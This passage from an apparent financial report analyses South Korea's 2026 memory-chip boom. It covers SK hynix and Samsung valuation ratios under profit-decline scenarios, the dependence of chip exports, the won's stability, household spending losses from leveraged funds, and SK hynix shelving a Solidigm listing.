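The lower rows are realistic for a memory company. SK hynix's profit fell so far in the 2018–19 downturn that a price of five times its 2018 profit was 42 times its 2019 profit. Memory shares therefore often look cheapest relative to profit near the top of a cycle and most expensive near the bottom.

At third-quarter margins and unchanged volumes, a 36% price cut would halve the operating profit of Samsung's chip division, and a 40% cut would halve SK hynix's. Halving the profits of the whole market would require a larger cut, because the other companies in the index earn money too.

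Optimists replied that this cycle would last longer than earlier ones. According to MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026), C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor, expected margins to stay high and argued that chipmaking machines now take one to two years to arrive, which limits how much capacity companies can add. SK hynix's shares traded at 3.1 times the profit that analysts projected for 2027. If the forecasts were right and profits stayed at that level, the company would earn its market value in a little over three years. It also planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, roughly 11% of its mid-October market value.

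A price that low already allows for a steep fall in profits. In the example with four good years, the shares are worth 5.2 times current profit, almost exactly Goldman Sachs's ratio for the market, even though investors expect a 70% drop in the fifth year. A buyer at 5.1 times earnings therefore needed only that the boom last longer than other investors expected. The contracts and machine shortages make this plausible for 2027 and probably 2028. They are weaker evidence for later years, when Korean companies and CXMT should have new factories running.

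Morgan Stanley used the price-to-book ratio, which depends less on next year's profits. It compares a company's share price with its book value (what it owns minus what it owes) per share. Lee reported that the bank put the Korean market's forward ratio at 1.05, near its historical average. By this measure, Korean shares were reasonably priced in October but not unusually cheap.

If profits fall short of forecasts, the price-to-earnings ratio rises much more than the price-to-book ratio. Suppose a share costs 105 and its expected book value at the end of the year is 100. A price-to-earnings ratio of 5.1 then means expected profits of about 20.6. If profits are half that and dividends stay the same, book value at the end of the year is about 90, so the price-to-book ratio rises from 1.05 to 1.17, while the price-to-earnings ratio doubles. This comparison is rough because the two banks may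 not have covered the same companies.

Neither ratio helped much with timing. Morgan Stanley cautioned that outside risks and a shortage of cash made it hard to say when a lasting recovery would come. If profit forecasts had not changed, Goldman Sachs's ratio would have fallen to about 4.4 on 20 November and returned to about 5 on 3 December.

### Exports, the won and household spending

By November 2026, South Korea's exports depended on chips about as much as its stock market did. Chips made up more than half of exports that month, up from just over 24% in 2025. Chip exports reached about $63 billion, compared with $17 billion a year earlier, and accounted for three-quarters of the increase in total exports. Other exports also grew, by about 35%.

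Most of the increase in chip exports came from higher prices. If chip prices halved and volumes stayed the same, total exports would fall 26% from the November level but still be almost 50% higher than in November 2025. Price swings in either direction would affect economic growth less, because it is usually measured by real GDP, which excludes price changes. Higher memory prices raise company profits and tax revenue much more than they raise real GDP.

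The won showed no sign of a wider crisis. It gained slightly against the dollar while foreigners sold Korean shares, moving from 1,338.3 per dollar on 14 October to 1,321.3 on 3 December. Export earnings are the most likely reason. Exporters were bringing home record amounts of dollars, and those who exchanged them for won offset at least part of the demand for dollars from foreigners taking money out.

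The crash probably reduced household spending, but not by enough to threaten the economy. If people spend 3 won less for every 100 won they lose on shares, the 54 trillion won in losses on leveraged funds that Citigroup estimated in July would reduce spending by 1.6 trillion won. Losses five times as large would reduce it by about 8 trillion won, a tenth of November's chip export revenue. However, export income goes mainly to companies, while the losses were concentrated among certain investors. Someone who has lost most of their savings in a leveraged fund may cut spending by far more than 3 won for every 100 won lost.

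SK hynix stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its American storage subsidiary, and a sale of Solidigm shares to private investors beforehand. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, cited volatile markets and the fall in chip shares. The company had ample cash without the money from these sales, but a smaller supplier that needed to sell shares to pay for a factory would have had a harder time.
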